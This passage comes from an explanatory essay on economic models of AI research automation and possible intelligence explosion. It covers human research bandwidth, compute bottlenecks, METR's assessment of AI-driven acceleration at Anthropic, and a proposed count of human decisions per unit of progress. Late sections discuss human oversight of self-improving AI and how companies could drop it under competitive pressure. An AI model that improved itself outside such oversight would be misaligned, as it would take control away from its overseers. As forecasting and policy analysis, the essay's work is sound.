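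$$\text{ceiling} = \left(\frac{1}{h}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}.$$

| Human share of research work | Ceiling at $\sigma = 0$ | Ceiling at $\sigma = 0.5$ | Ceiling at $\sigma = 0.61$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 25 | 62 |
| 5% | 20 | 400 | about 2,170 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | about 134,000 |

Tadepalli's baseline value for $\sigma$, 0.61, comes from an earlier model by the research institute Epoch AI. Tadepalli's range is 0 to 0.83, so two economists who agree that people will keep 5 percent of the work can still disagree about the ceiling by a factor of more than a hundred. There is no ceiling if $\sigma$ is 1 or higher.

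The higher ceilings depend on using less human judgment per unit of research. When $h$ is 20 percent and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the staff do five times as much human work while output rises 25 times, so each unit of research gets a fifth as much human work as before. This is realistic where AI can replace careful choices with more trials, as Karpathy's autoresearch agent did. It is less realistic for deciding whether a new model is safe to release, because someone still has to make that decision, even with a thousand more test results.

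Getting near a ceiling also takes a lot of AI work. If people do 5 percent of the tasks, $\sigma$ is 0.5, and the AI systems supply 100 times as much work as the human staff, output rises about 87-fold, far below the 400-fold ceiling.

### Decisions that people have to keep making

The share $h$ is an average, so it doesn't show how the human work is divided up. Much of it may consist of short decisions, such as which of two directions to follow or whether a failed test means an idea is bad. Suppose each agent needs 5 minutes of human judgment a day. A thousand agents then need 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours, which would take about 10 people working eight hours each. A hundred thousand agents would need about 1,040 people.

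A company with 500 researchers who did nothing else could direct at most 48,000 agents, or 96 per person, however many computers it bought. If each agent does as much research in a day as one person used to, the 5 minutes of direction are about 1 percent of the work, and 96 is the ceiling $1/h$ for fixed proportions.

Faster agents don't raise this limit if they also need human decisions proportionally more often. An agent that worked ten times as fast would need 50 minutes of judgment a day, and the 500 researchers could direct only 4,800 such agents. Agents may also lose time waiting, since one that needs a 5-minute decision at six in the evening may be idle until morning.

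The company can raise the limit on how many agents its staff can direct by shortening each decision, grouping similar ones, or letting the agents settle the easy cases. Cutting each decision from 5 minutes to 30 seconds would let the same people direct ten times as many agents. But people may start approving whatever the agents propose and no longer contribute much judgment.

A one-time human input can delay a project, but it doesn't limit the project's speed afterward. Suppose people spend 100,000 hours writing instructions, tests and scoring rules, and the agents need nothing more from them. Fifty people each working 2,000 hours a year would finish in a year, so the project would start a year later. It could then grow from 1,000 agents to 100,000 without any more human time.

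### From economic growth to AI takeoff

Cunningham and colleagues trace the economics of recursive self-improvement back to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* by Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017). The three economists treated research as a collection of tasks, some for machines and some for people:

$$\dot A = A^{\phi}\left(\int_0^1 X_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho < 0.$$

Here $A$ is the stock of ideas, $\dot A$ is how fast it grows, and $X_i$ is the amount of work on task $i$. A negative $\rho$ means the elasticity $\sigma$ is below 1, since $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$. The exponent $\phi$ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If $\phi$ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more research than the last.

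People enter as $S$, the number of researchers. As machines become plentiful, the growth of ideas becomes proportional to

$$A^{\phi}\left(\frac{1}{h}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}} S,$$

so the ceiling from the example acts as a multiplier on the human staff. If $h$ falls to 5 percent and stays there, research speeds up, but ideas get harder to find and the growth rate eventually returns to its old level. Growth stays higher if automation continues. When machines take over a constant fraction $\theta$ of the remaining human tasks each year, and the number of researchers grows at a rate $g_S$, the growth rate of ideas settles at

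$$g_A = \frac{\theta/(1-\sigma) + g_S}{1-\phi}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $\phi = 0$ and a constant staff, automating 10 percent of the remaining tasks each year keeps ideas growing by 20 percent a year. The same people can sustain this growth because they concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

If $h$ reaches zero, machines $K$ replace the researchers in the equation, which becomes $\dot A = K A^{\phi}$. For any $\phi$ above zero, growth then accelerates so much that $A$ becomes infinite in finite time. No real process does that, but the result shows how eliminating human work differs from reducing it. Cutting the human share from 5 percent to 1 percent raises the ceiling, which disappears only when the share reaches zero.

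Aghion and colleagues also explain that full automation might not lead to explosive growth, because ideas could become so hard to find that $\phi$ is negative. Growth would then slow even if research needed no people. They compare AI to a fisherman who may be more skilled but can't add fish to the pond. Charles Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, still expects such "weak links" to slow any acceleration. He points out that people haven't become 100 million times more productive, even though a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s.

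Tom Davidson's 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds* applied this kind of model to AI development itself. Its central quantity is effective compute, the product of the computing power that goes into training a model and the efficiency of the software:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{training compute} \times \text{software efficiency}.$$

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that Davidson divided AI research and chip development into many tasks and estimated how much additional effective compute it would take to go from automating 20 percent of them to automating all of them. The human share of tasks falls from 80 percent to zero as AI systems improve. Automating tasks speeds up research, which raises software efficiency and makes the remaining tasks easier to automate.

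The size of Davidson's gap reflects an opinion about how hard people are to replace, and it helps determine the forecast date of full automation. If full automation takes 10,000 times the effective compute of 20 percent automation, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, crossing the gap takes four years, or less if AI speeds up the research along the way. Someone who thinks the last tasks are much harder to automate would choose a larger gap, and someone who thinks people will always be necessary would say that no amount of effective compute is enough.

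With Davidson's own settings, the model predicted human-level general AI in 2040. Computing power and software then improved faster than he had expected, and updating the model to reflect this moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Because the update is based on measurable inputs to AI progress, it is not evidence for or against the assumption that the human share falls to zero.

### Models that start from full automation

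By 2025, several economists were studying what would happen once AI research no longer needed human work. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Davidson assume that AI research is already fully automated. The result depends on one number, $r$, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done to date doubles.

More efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, so $r$ determines whether progress speeds up. If $r = 2$, doubling the total research makes the software four times as efficient. The next doubling takes twice as much research, but four times as many AI researchers do it, so it takes half as long. Leaving out duplicated work, each doubling takes

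$$2^{1-r}$$

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

Tadepalli reports that Eth and Davidson put $r$ between 1 and 4. Other researchers' central estimates run from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models. Eth and Davidson describe a future without human researchers, but people did nearly all the research from which such estimates come. Their forecast assumes that a growing population of AI copies would get the same returns as a growing population of human researchers did.

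Tadepalli objects that this assumes enough workers can make up for any lack of skill. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If adding workers can't supply research taste, an $r$ above 1 doesn't guarantee acceleration while AI still lacks that taste.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, also assume an AI that can fully replace human researchers, but they add the computers on which research runs its experiments. Leaving out a constant, their equation is

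$$\dot A \propto A^{\phi}\, F\!\left(K_{\text{res}},\; H + \frac{A K_{\text{inf}}}{c}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

$A$ is now the quality of the algorithms. $F$ combines $K_{\text{res}}$, the computing power for experiments, with the total number of researchers, which is the human staff $H$ plus the AI copies. The number of copies depends on $K_{\text{inf}}$, the computing power available to run them, and $c$, the amount each copy uses. The exponent $\lambda$ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work.

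Whitfill and Wu add human researchers and AI copies together, so the human share of research labor soon becomes negligible. A company with 1,000 researchers and a million equally good copies would lose 0.1 percent of its research labor if every person left. The result also depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers of either kind and computing power for experiments. If it is above 1, better thinking can replace experiments, and an explosion is possible. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of experiments caps research effort. An explosion would then require $\phi$ above 1, and in that case human researchers alone could have started one.

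To estimate this elasticity, Whitfill and Wu used data on wages, staff and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power got much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means researchers and computing power can easily substitute for each other. But the best models also grew, so experiments near their size became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

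These results support opposite forecasts, and the data are too weak to show which is right. The dataset has only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company kept the same ratio of research computing to training computing in every year. The choice between the two estimates depends on whether researchers can predict from a small experiment how an idea will work in a large model. In one case, a method that did well in a small experiment by Anthropic's automated researchers produced no clear gain in production training.

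### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives research taste its own place in the equation. Its AI Futures Model has the form

$$\dot S = S^{1-\beta}\, T\, X.$$

$S$ is software efficiency, and $\beta$ describes how much harder improvements get as the software advances. $T$ is research taste, which determines how much a project learns from each experiment. $X$ is the rate at which the project runs experiments, and it combines coding work with computing power.

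At first, people contribute to both $T$ and $X$ by choosing experiments and writing code alongside AI. They write code until an "Automated Coder" arrives, which can replace a company's whole coding staff. The model gives the median human researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher in the top 0.1 percent about 3.7. AI replaces each researcher whose taste it exceeds, and $T$ is the average taste of those who are left, including the AI. Once AI matches the best person, which the model's developers call a "Superhuman AI Researcher", all human researchers are obsolete and $h$ is zero.

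The developers think an explosion would come mainly from taste. If computing power stays fixed and each doubling of software efficiency $S$ produces $m$ doublings of taste, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to $S^{m-\beta}$. This rate rises over time if $m$ exceeds $\beta$, meaning that taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. That happens in 38 percent of the simulations. With the median settings that *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports, $m$ is less than $\beta$, and each doubling of efficiency takes 20 percent longer than the last.

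In this equation, taste multiplies the value of experiments but takes no time to exercise. A company in the model could run a thousand times as many experiments, and its human researchers would choose all of them as well as before. The model therefore leaves out the queue that forms when 100,000 agents each need 5 minutes of human judgment. Someone who thinks taste must come from humans could hold $T$ at its human level, but would also have to limit how many choices people can make in a day.

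In the model, computing power limits research progress even before AI has good research taste. Coding work has diminishing returns, so four times as many coders do only about twice as much useful work, and experiments still have to run on a limited number of computers. The developers' 90 percent range for the research speedup from unlimited coding work is 2 to 201 times, so fully automating coding could make little difference to research or transform it almost immediately.

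In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the developers, gave 2030 as his median date for the Automated Coder and 2031 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. His colleague Eli Lifland put the Automated Coder in mid-2032. These dates rely heavily on the time horizon measured by METR, an evaluation nonprofit. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing one assumption about the trend in time horizons could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

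The simpler model doesn't separate taste from coding, so its forecast of 99 percent automation doesn't specify what the last 1 percent is. With a human share of 1 percent, the ceiling on research output is 100 times today's level under fixed proportions and 10,000 times at $\sigma = 0.5$. Either would be an enormous acceleration, even though people would still be necessary.

### Limits to running research in parallel

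In most of these models, research can go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work on it at once. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, doubts this. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of a robot factory. No number of extra engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then start on the next round.

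Trammell therefore limits useful research to whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the ability to divide work and put the results back together:

$$R_{\text{useful}} = \min(R, P).$$

$R$ stands for researchers, computers and other inputs. $P$ stands for what Trammell calls parallelization technology, such as the software that coordinates a team of agents. If $P$ grows at least as fast as the inputs, the usual forecasts hold. If $P$ grows more slowly than the inputs but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later. If $P$ grows just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

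One reason for the limit is that some steps have to follow others. If every improvement depends on the result of a training run that takes ten days, a company gets about 36 rounds a year. More computers let it try more ideas in each round but don't increase the number of rounds. Faster chips or shorter experiments would allow more rounds.

The other reason is coordination. AI copies can share code, notes and memories in ways that people can't, so replacing human researchers with AI might raise $P$ a great deal. But copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, as Anthropic's automated researchers did until people gave each one its own direction. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

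People have no role in Trammell's equation once research is fully automated. Before that, they could well be part of $P$. If only people can divide the work and decide which results to combine, the number of agents a company can use depends on its human research bandwidth, meaning how much directing and judging its researchers can do in a given time. The limit becomes purely technical when software can also do that coordination.

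### A shortage of people or a shortage of computers

A slow research program doesn't reveal which input it lacks. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same computers, with twice the computers and the same researchers, and with twice as much of both. The limits in these models would lead to different answers:

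| What holds research up | Twice the human researchers | Twice the computers |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that only people can make | Helps | Doesn't help |
| Too few AI researchers running | Helps a little | Helps |
| Experiments waiting for computers | Doesn't help | Helps |
| Experiments that must follow one another | Doesn't help | Doesn't help unless the chips are faster |
| Improvements that work only in larger models | Doesn't help | Helps |

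The last row could matter a great deal. Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues of improvements in training between 2012 and 2023. The improvements they could account for made training 6,930 times as efficient at the largest scale, but without those that depend on scale, the gain was only about 2.6 times. To show what this could mean, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which a model's capability is

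$$C = \min(A, T)\times T,$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ the computing power for training. Better algorithms help only until $A$ reaches $T$. After that, capability stays at $T^2$ until someone builds more computers, even if AI researchers keep inventing better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues note that companies may have found so many improvements of this kind because they were planning to scale up anyway, so a company with fixed computers might look for different ones.

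A shortage of compute can easily look like a shortage of human research time. Suppose agents produce ten times as many ideas as a company can test, and its researchers spend their days choosing among them. They have to choose so carefully only because the company lacks the compute to run more experiments. With enough compute, it could test most of the ideas and choose among them based on the results. Human time can also be the limit, as when computers sit idle because nobody has decided what to run.

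### Whether the human share will reach zero

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts that AI will become central to building its successors but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) says a runaway loop would have to run without outside help, improve by more in each round than in the last, and lose no efficiency. He thinks friction will prevent this, because adding agents and computers also adds waste and repetition.

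Agents work best on one score at a time, which is the friction most relevant to human inputs. Lambert says the best researchers do the harder job of making many improvements work together in one model. In the training that follows pretraining, he says, more than 90 percent of the difficulty is in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. If only people can do this job, it is a recurring human input that grows as agents find more improvements to combine. Karpathy's agent combined 20 improvements in one small model, but they all served a single score.

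In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), technologist and novelist Ramez Naam argues that even a fully autonomous loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than the current one to sustain itself. His argument is about diminishing returns. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so keeping up the same pace takes ever more resources. His conclusion could hold even if $h$ were zero in the equations.

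Naam's chart of the loop's strength uses a model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own estimate puts the loop closer to sustaining itself than his does. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate that a loop can sustain itself if each additional point makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points since early 2025. That works out to 9 percent per point, a bit more than half of the threshold.

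Cunningham and colleagues point out that the four-times figure is very likely too high. With the rest of their calculation unchanged, Naam's shortfall of 5 to 10 times would mean the 16 points had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. An estimate in METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* falls in between, at about 2.8 times. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising, so a loop that is too weak now could become strong enough. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

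Other forecasters, including Kokotajlo and Jack Clark, expect the human share to disappear soon. In May 2026, Clark put the chance of a self-building AI by the end of 2028 at 60 percent. Even if they are right, progress might not then accelerate, because that also depends on computers and diminishing returns. Lifland, for example, gave a 60 percent chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within three years.

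Progress could also accelerate without the human share ever reaching zero. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some tasks, but their share shrinks as the technology level $A$ rises:

$$h = A^{-\mu}.$$

The ceiling rises as $h$ falls, and if it rises faster than ideas get harder to find, the need for human research time never halts progress. The cost of running AI also has to fall fast enough, or the company can't run enough AI researchers to reach the ceiling.

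Tadepalli estimates how fast $h$ falls by combining METR's time horizon with the lengths of METR's test tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If people did 20 percent of research now, they would do 8 percent after one doubling and about 3 percent after two, which would take less than nine months. Part of this trend comes from larger training runs, so the horizon would double more slowly with a fixed supply of computers.

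Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations across the plausible values. The human share shrank fast enough for a sustained acceleration in 85 percent of them, while AI became cheaper to run fast enough in only 56 percent. Both happened in 49 percent, but Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion. In 80 percent of the simulations, the cost of running AI was a tighter limit than the human share. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so the real limits on computing could be tighter.

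The estimate of human research time depends on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI. If that is true, AI would automate short tasks first, including 5-minute decisions about which problem to pursue. But in the Princeton-led study of open-ended research, agents ran hundreds of experiments competently and then abandoned promising questions after a few failed tests. If brief judgments like these are the last to be automated, the time horizon can keep doubling while the human share of research hardly falls.

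## How much human time AI development still used in late 2026

The figures that AI companies publish capture little of the brief human judgments that AI may be slowest to take over. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released data on how much code their models write and how much work their agents do, and Anthropic let an outside group study its records for eleven weeks. The data suggest that an hour of a researcher's time now produces more than it did a year earlier, but it is less clear from them how many of those hours AI development still needs.

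### Eight times the code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's June essay *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

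Eight times the code isn't eight times the research, because writing code is only part of the job. Suppose an engineer spends a share $c$ of the week writing code and the rest deciding what to build, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. If only the coding gets eight times faster, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-c)+c/8}.$$

With $c = 0.5$, this is about 1.8. Even if the code appeared instantly, it would be only 2.

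Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, so it didn't save anyone four years of work.

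A person or an AI also has to check the code. An engineer who spent an hour a day in 2024 reading other people's changes would need eight hours to read eight times as much at the same speed. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck. A Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they go in. People had missed all the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website claude.ai, and the company estimates that the Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of them.

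Anthropic's figure of four times the output comes from a March 2026 poll in which 130 employees estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. Answers like these are weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, it objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted that people are poor at estimating such effects. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. *My picture of the present in AI*, which gave an outside estimate before Mythos Preview was announced, estimated that AI had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast.

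### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied staff surveys, headcount, AI usage, the computing power used for training, and benchmark scores for both released and unreleased models. Anthropic also gave them its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze the data.

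METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the result depends a good deal on the method:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, with the earlier pace as 1 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
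| Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A pace of 1.9 means Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in almost two years at the earlier rate. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

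Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased internal models rule out the explanation that the data show only one jump, at Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace. The public models alone would allow that explanation. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

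METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 percent of that increase, the pace would have been about 1.18 without AI's added help. AI would then have made progress about 1.6 times as fast, on top of whatever help it was already giving before October 2025. This is far less than eight times the code or four times the output.

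Progress can speed up without each step taking less human time. If Anthropic's research staff had stayed the same size, 1.9 times the progress would mean about half as much human time per point on the index, but if the staff had also grown by a factor of 1.9, the time per point would be unchanged. The estimate that AI causes most of the acceleration is evidence against the second case, but it doesn't show how far human time per point has fallen. Points may also get harder to gain as models improve, in which case the amount of research has grown faster than the scores.

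*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is the assessment's most important finding about human research bandwidth, because decisions that only people can make would be such a bottleneck. It is also one of the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

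The redactions are a problem because a company's public summary can differ from what it believes privately. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report, in which the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

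### Eight hours of work in 4.4

METR has also tried to measure human time directly. Its paper *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, which gives an existing model further training, as much as possible. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

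In METR's earlier trials, developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. In early 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. In a later round, which METR (2026) reported in February, developers from the first study took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI and newly recruited ones took 4 percent less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought the true speedup could be much higher, because the developers and tasks that gained most from AI were dropping out of the experiment. Comparing two AI models avoids this problem, since developers who already depend on AI have less reason to stay out of a trial in which everyone gets a capable model.

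The pilot measures the human hours needed to reach a fixed result, which comes closer to measuring human bandwidth than lines of code or benchmark scores do. If each new model cut human time to 55 percent of its previous level, that time would fall to about 24 minutes by the fourth model after Fable 5. But two models are too few to tell whether the time will keep falling or level off, perhaps at an hour that people spend understanding the problem.

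The task also has a clear score, since anyone can time a script. Agents have done well on such tasks without much human help, so some of the 4.4 hours may have been unnecessary even with Fable 5. Running agents alone on the same task with the same computing budget would show how much the people contributed. On a task without a score, human time might fall more slowly.

### The decisions that people still make

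OpenAI's researchers now run coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that agents at the company already do three days of work for every day its human researchers do.

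If people do one day's work in every four, the human share is 25 percent. The $h$ that sets the ceiling on research output in economic models counts only work that AI can't do, so it is a different quantity. People may be doing some work out of habit that AI could do, which would make the true $h$ smaller than 25 percent. Agents may also be doing a lot of low-value work because they are cheap to run, in which case 25 percent would understate how much the research depends on people. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments.

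According to OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The *Technical primer* published on November 30 by the British government's AI Security Institute describes AI companies in general the same way. Its wording on priorities, ideas and results is almost identical to OpenAI's from September, so it may not be independent evidence. Anthropic describes its own situation similarly, saying that people are still better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach has failed.

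Agents are also giving people more to decide. Anthropic's staff have used Claude to produce far more ideas, tools and new projects than the company can pursue. An organization in this position can be short of human judgment even though each person gets more done.

AI companies may be short of computers, which would force people to choose among ideas more carefully. Anthropic says progress in large-scale research depends mostly on tools and resources, because these determine how many experiments a company can run at once and how quickly.

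### Needed, customary or kept for oversight

Suppose Claude proposes ten experiments and a researcher picks one. The researcher may have chosen better than Claude would have. Or Claude might have chosen the same experiment, and the company asks a person only out of habit. Or the company may want a person to know what its agents are doing, regardless of who chooses better. The record shows only that a person made the decision, and the figures on code, speed and shares of work can't distinguish these cases either.

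The best recent evidence that people are needed comes from tests of judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's time-horizon measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's employees found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

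The evaluation task matters because, if models can't design new evaluations, an improvement loop that runs out of good ones has to wait for people to design more. Most first proposals for an evaluation are probably not very good, so the weight the result deserves depends on how often METR's staff would call a human colleague's design useful.

Other evidence suggests that some human decisions are becoming unnecessary. When researchers were about to take a detour, newer Claude models proposed a better next step more often than older ones. For a year, Anthropic's staff have also been correcting, redirecting and taking over from Claude less often, even on the hardest tasks. On the most open-ended of these, Claude succeeded in 76 percent of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged whether the sessions succeeded, so the success rate may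 be too high, and the rise may partly reflect changes in which tasks engineers gave Claude.

Companies say they intend to leave some decisions to people even if AI could make them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that because alignment is so uncertain, AI must not improve itself without human oversight. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Each company would stop at a limit until it could understand and monitor its systems well enough to meet a set milestone. Under such a rule, the time people need to understand a model could set the pace of AI development, even if agents could do all the research.

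Human input kept for oversight is recurring but not technically necessary, so a company could remove it in a week if it stopped caring about the risk or feared losing to a competitor. Forecasters who treat this input as a permanent limit are predicting what companies and governments will choose to do, which benchmarks can't measure.

More data like this may not resolve the disagreement. At a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), experts disagreed about whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* explains that they held different assumptions about how AI research works, so each side could interpret new evidence as consistent with its own view. Someone who thinks human judgment is the scarce input can accept that Claude writes 80 percent of the code, or 99 percent, and still expect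 a limit to progress.

### Counting decisions instead of code

The measure that would test these views is the number of human decisions per unit of progress, followed over time. If people make $D_t$ decisions about the direction of the research in period $t$, and the models gain $\Delta C_t$ points on a fixed scale, it is

$$d_t = \frac{D_t}{\Delta C_t}.$$

Suppose a company's researchers make 100,000 such decisions in one year while its models gain 10 points, and 120,000 the next year while the models gain 20. People have made more decisions, but the number per point has fallen from 10,000 to 6,000. If it keeps falling by 40 percent a year, it will be below 500 after another five years. If it levels off at 5,000, each further doubling of the pace will take twice as many decisions, and the supply of researchers will limit progress.

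A count of human decisions can fall even when people are thinking as much as before. Someone who used to approve every experiment, for example, may now approve a month's plan at once, which turns a hundred decisions into one. Recording hours as well would show this. The measure also has to include work that is hard to score, because that is probably where people matter most.

Even a falling $d_t$ wouldn't show whether the remaining human decisions were needed. To find out, a company could have a researcher and an agent each write down a choice, then pick at random which one to follow. If the agent's choices led to equally good results over several hundred decisions, the human decisions were customary rather than necessary. If the agent's choices led to worse results, people were contributing something, and repeating the test with each new model would show whether the difference was shrinking.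 The company should leave decisions it keeps for oversight, such as whether to release a model, out of the test and count them separately.

The companies already collect some of the data this would require. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first measure is the closest to what is needed. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and full automation may be near by the end of that year. But AI's share of the work can rise because agents do more, even if people make as many decisions per point of progress as before.

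Counting corrections per session creates a similar problem. If staff used to step in during 40 percent of sessions and now step in during 10 percent, but run eight times as many sessions, they step in twice as often in total. Whether that is more or less human input per unit of progress depends on what the extra sessions achieved.

The second part of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November under the subtitle *The jagged frontier*, covers how researchers divide their time and how the company scores on its own version of the capabilities index. Dividing the hours researchers spend directing and judging by the gain in those scores would give a rough version of $d_t$. Outside evaluators could calculate the same ratio at Anthropic, which plans to let them work inside the company with access to internal data. Publishing the ratio would probably reveal much less to competitors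 than the details Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.
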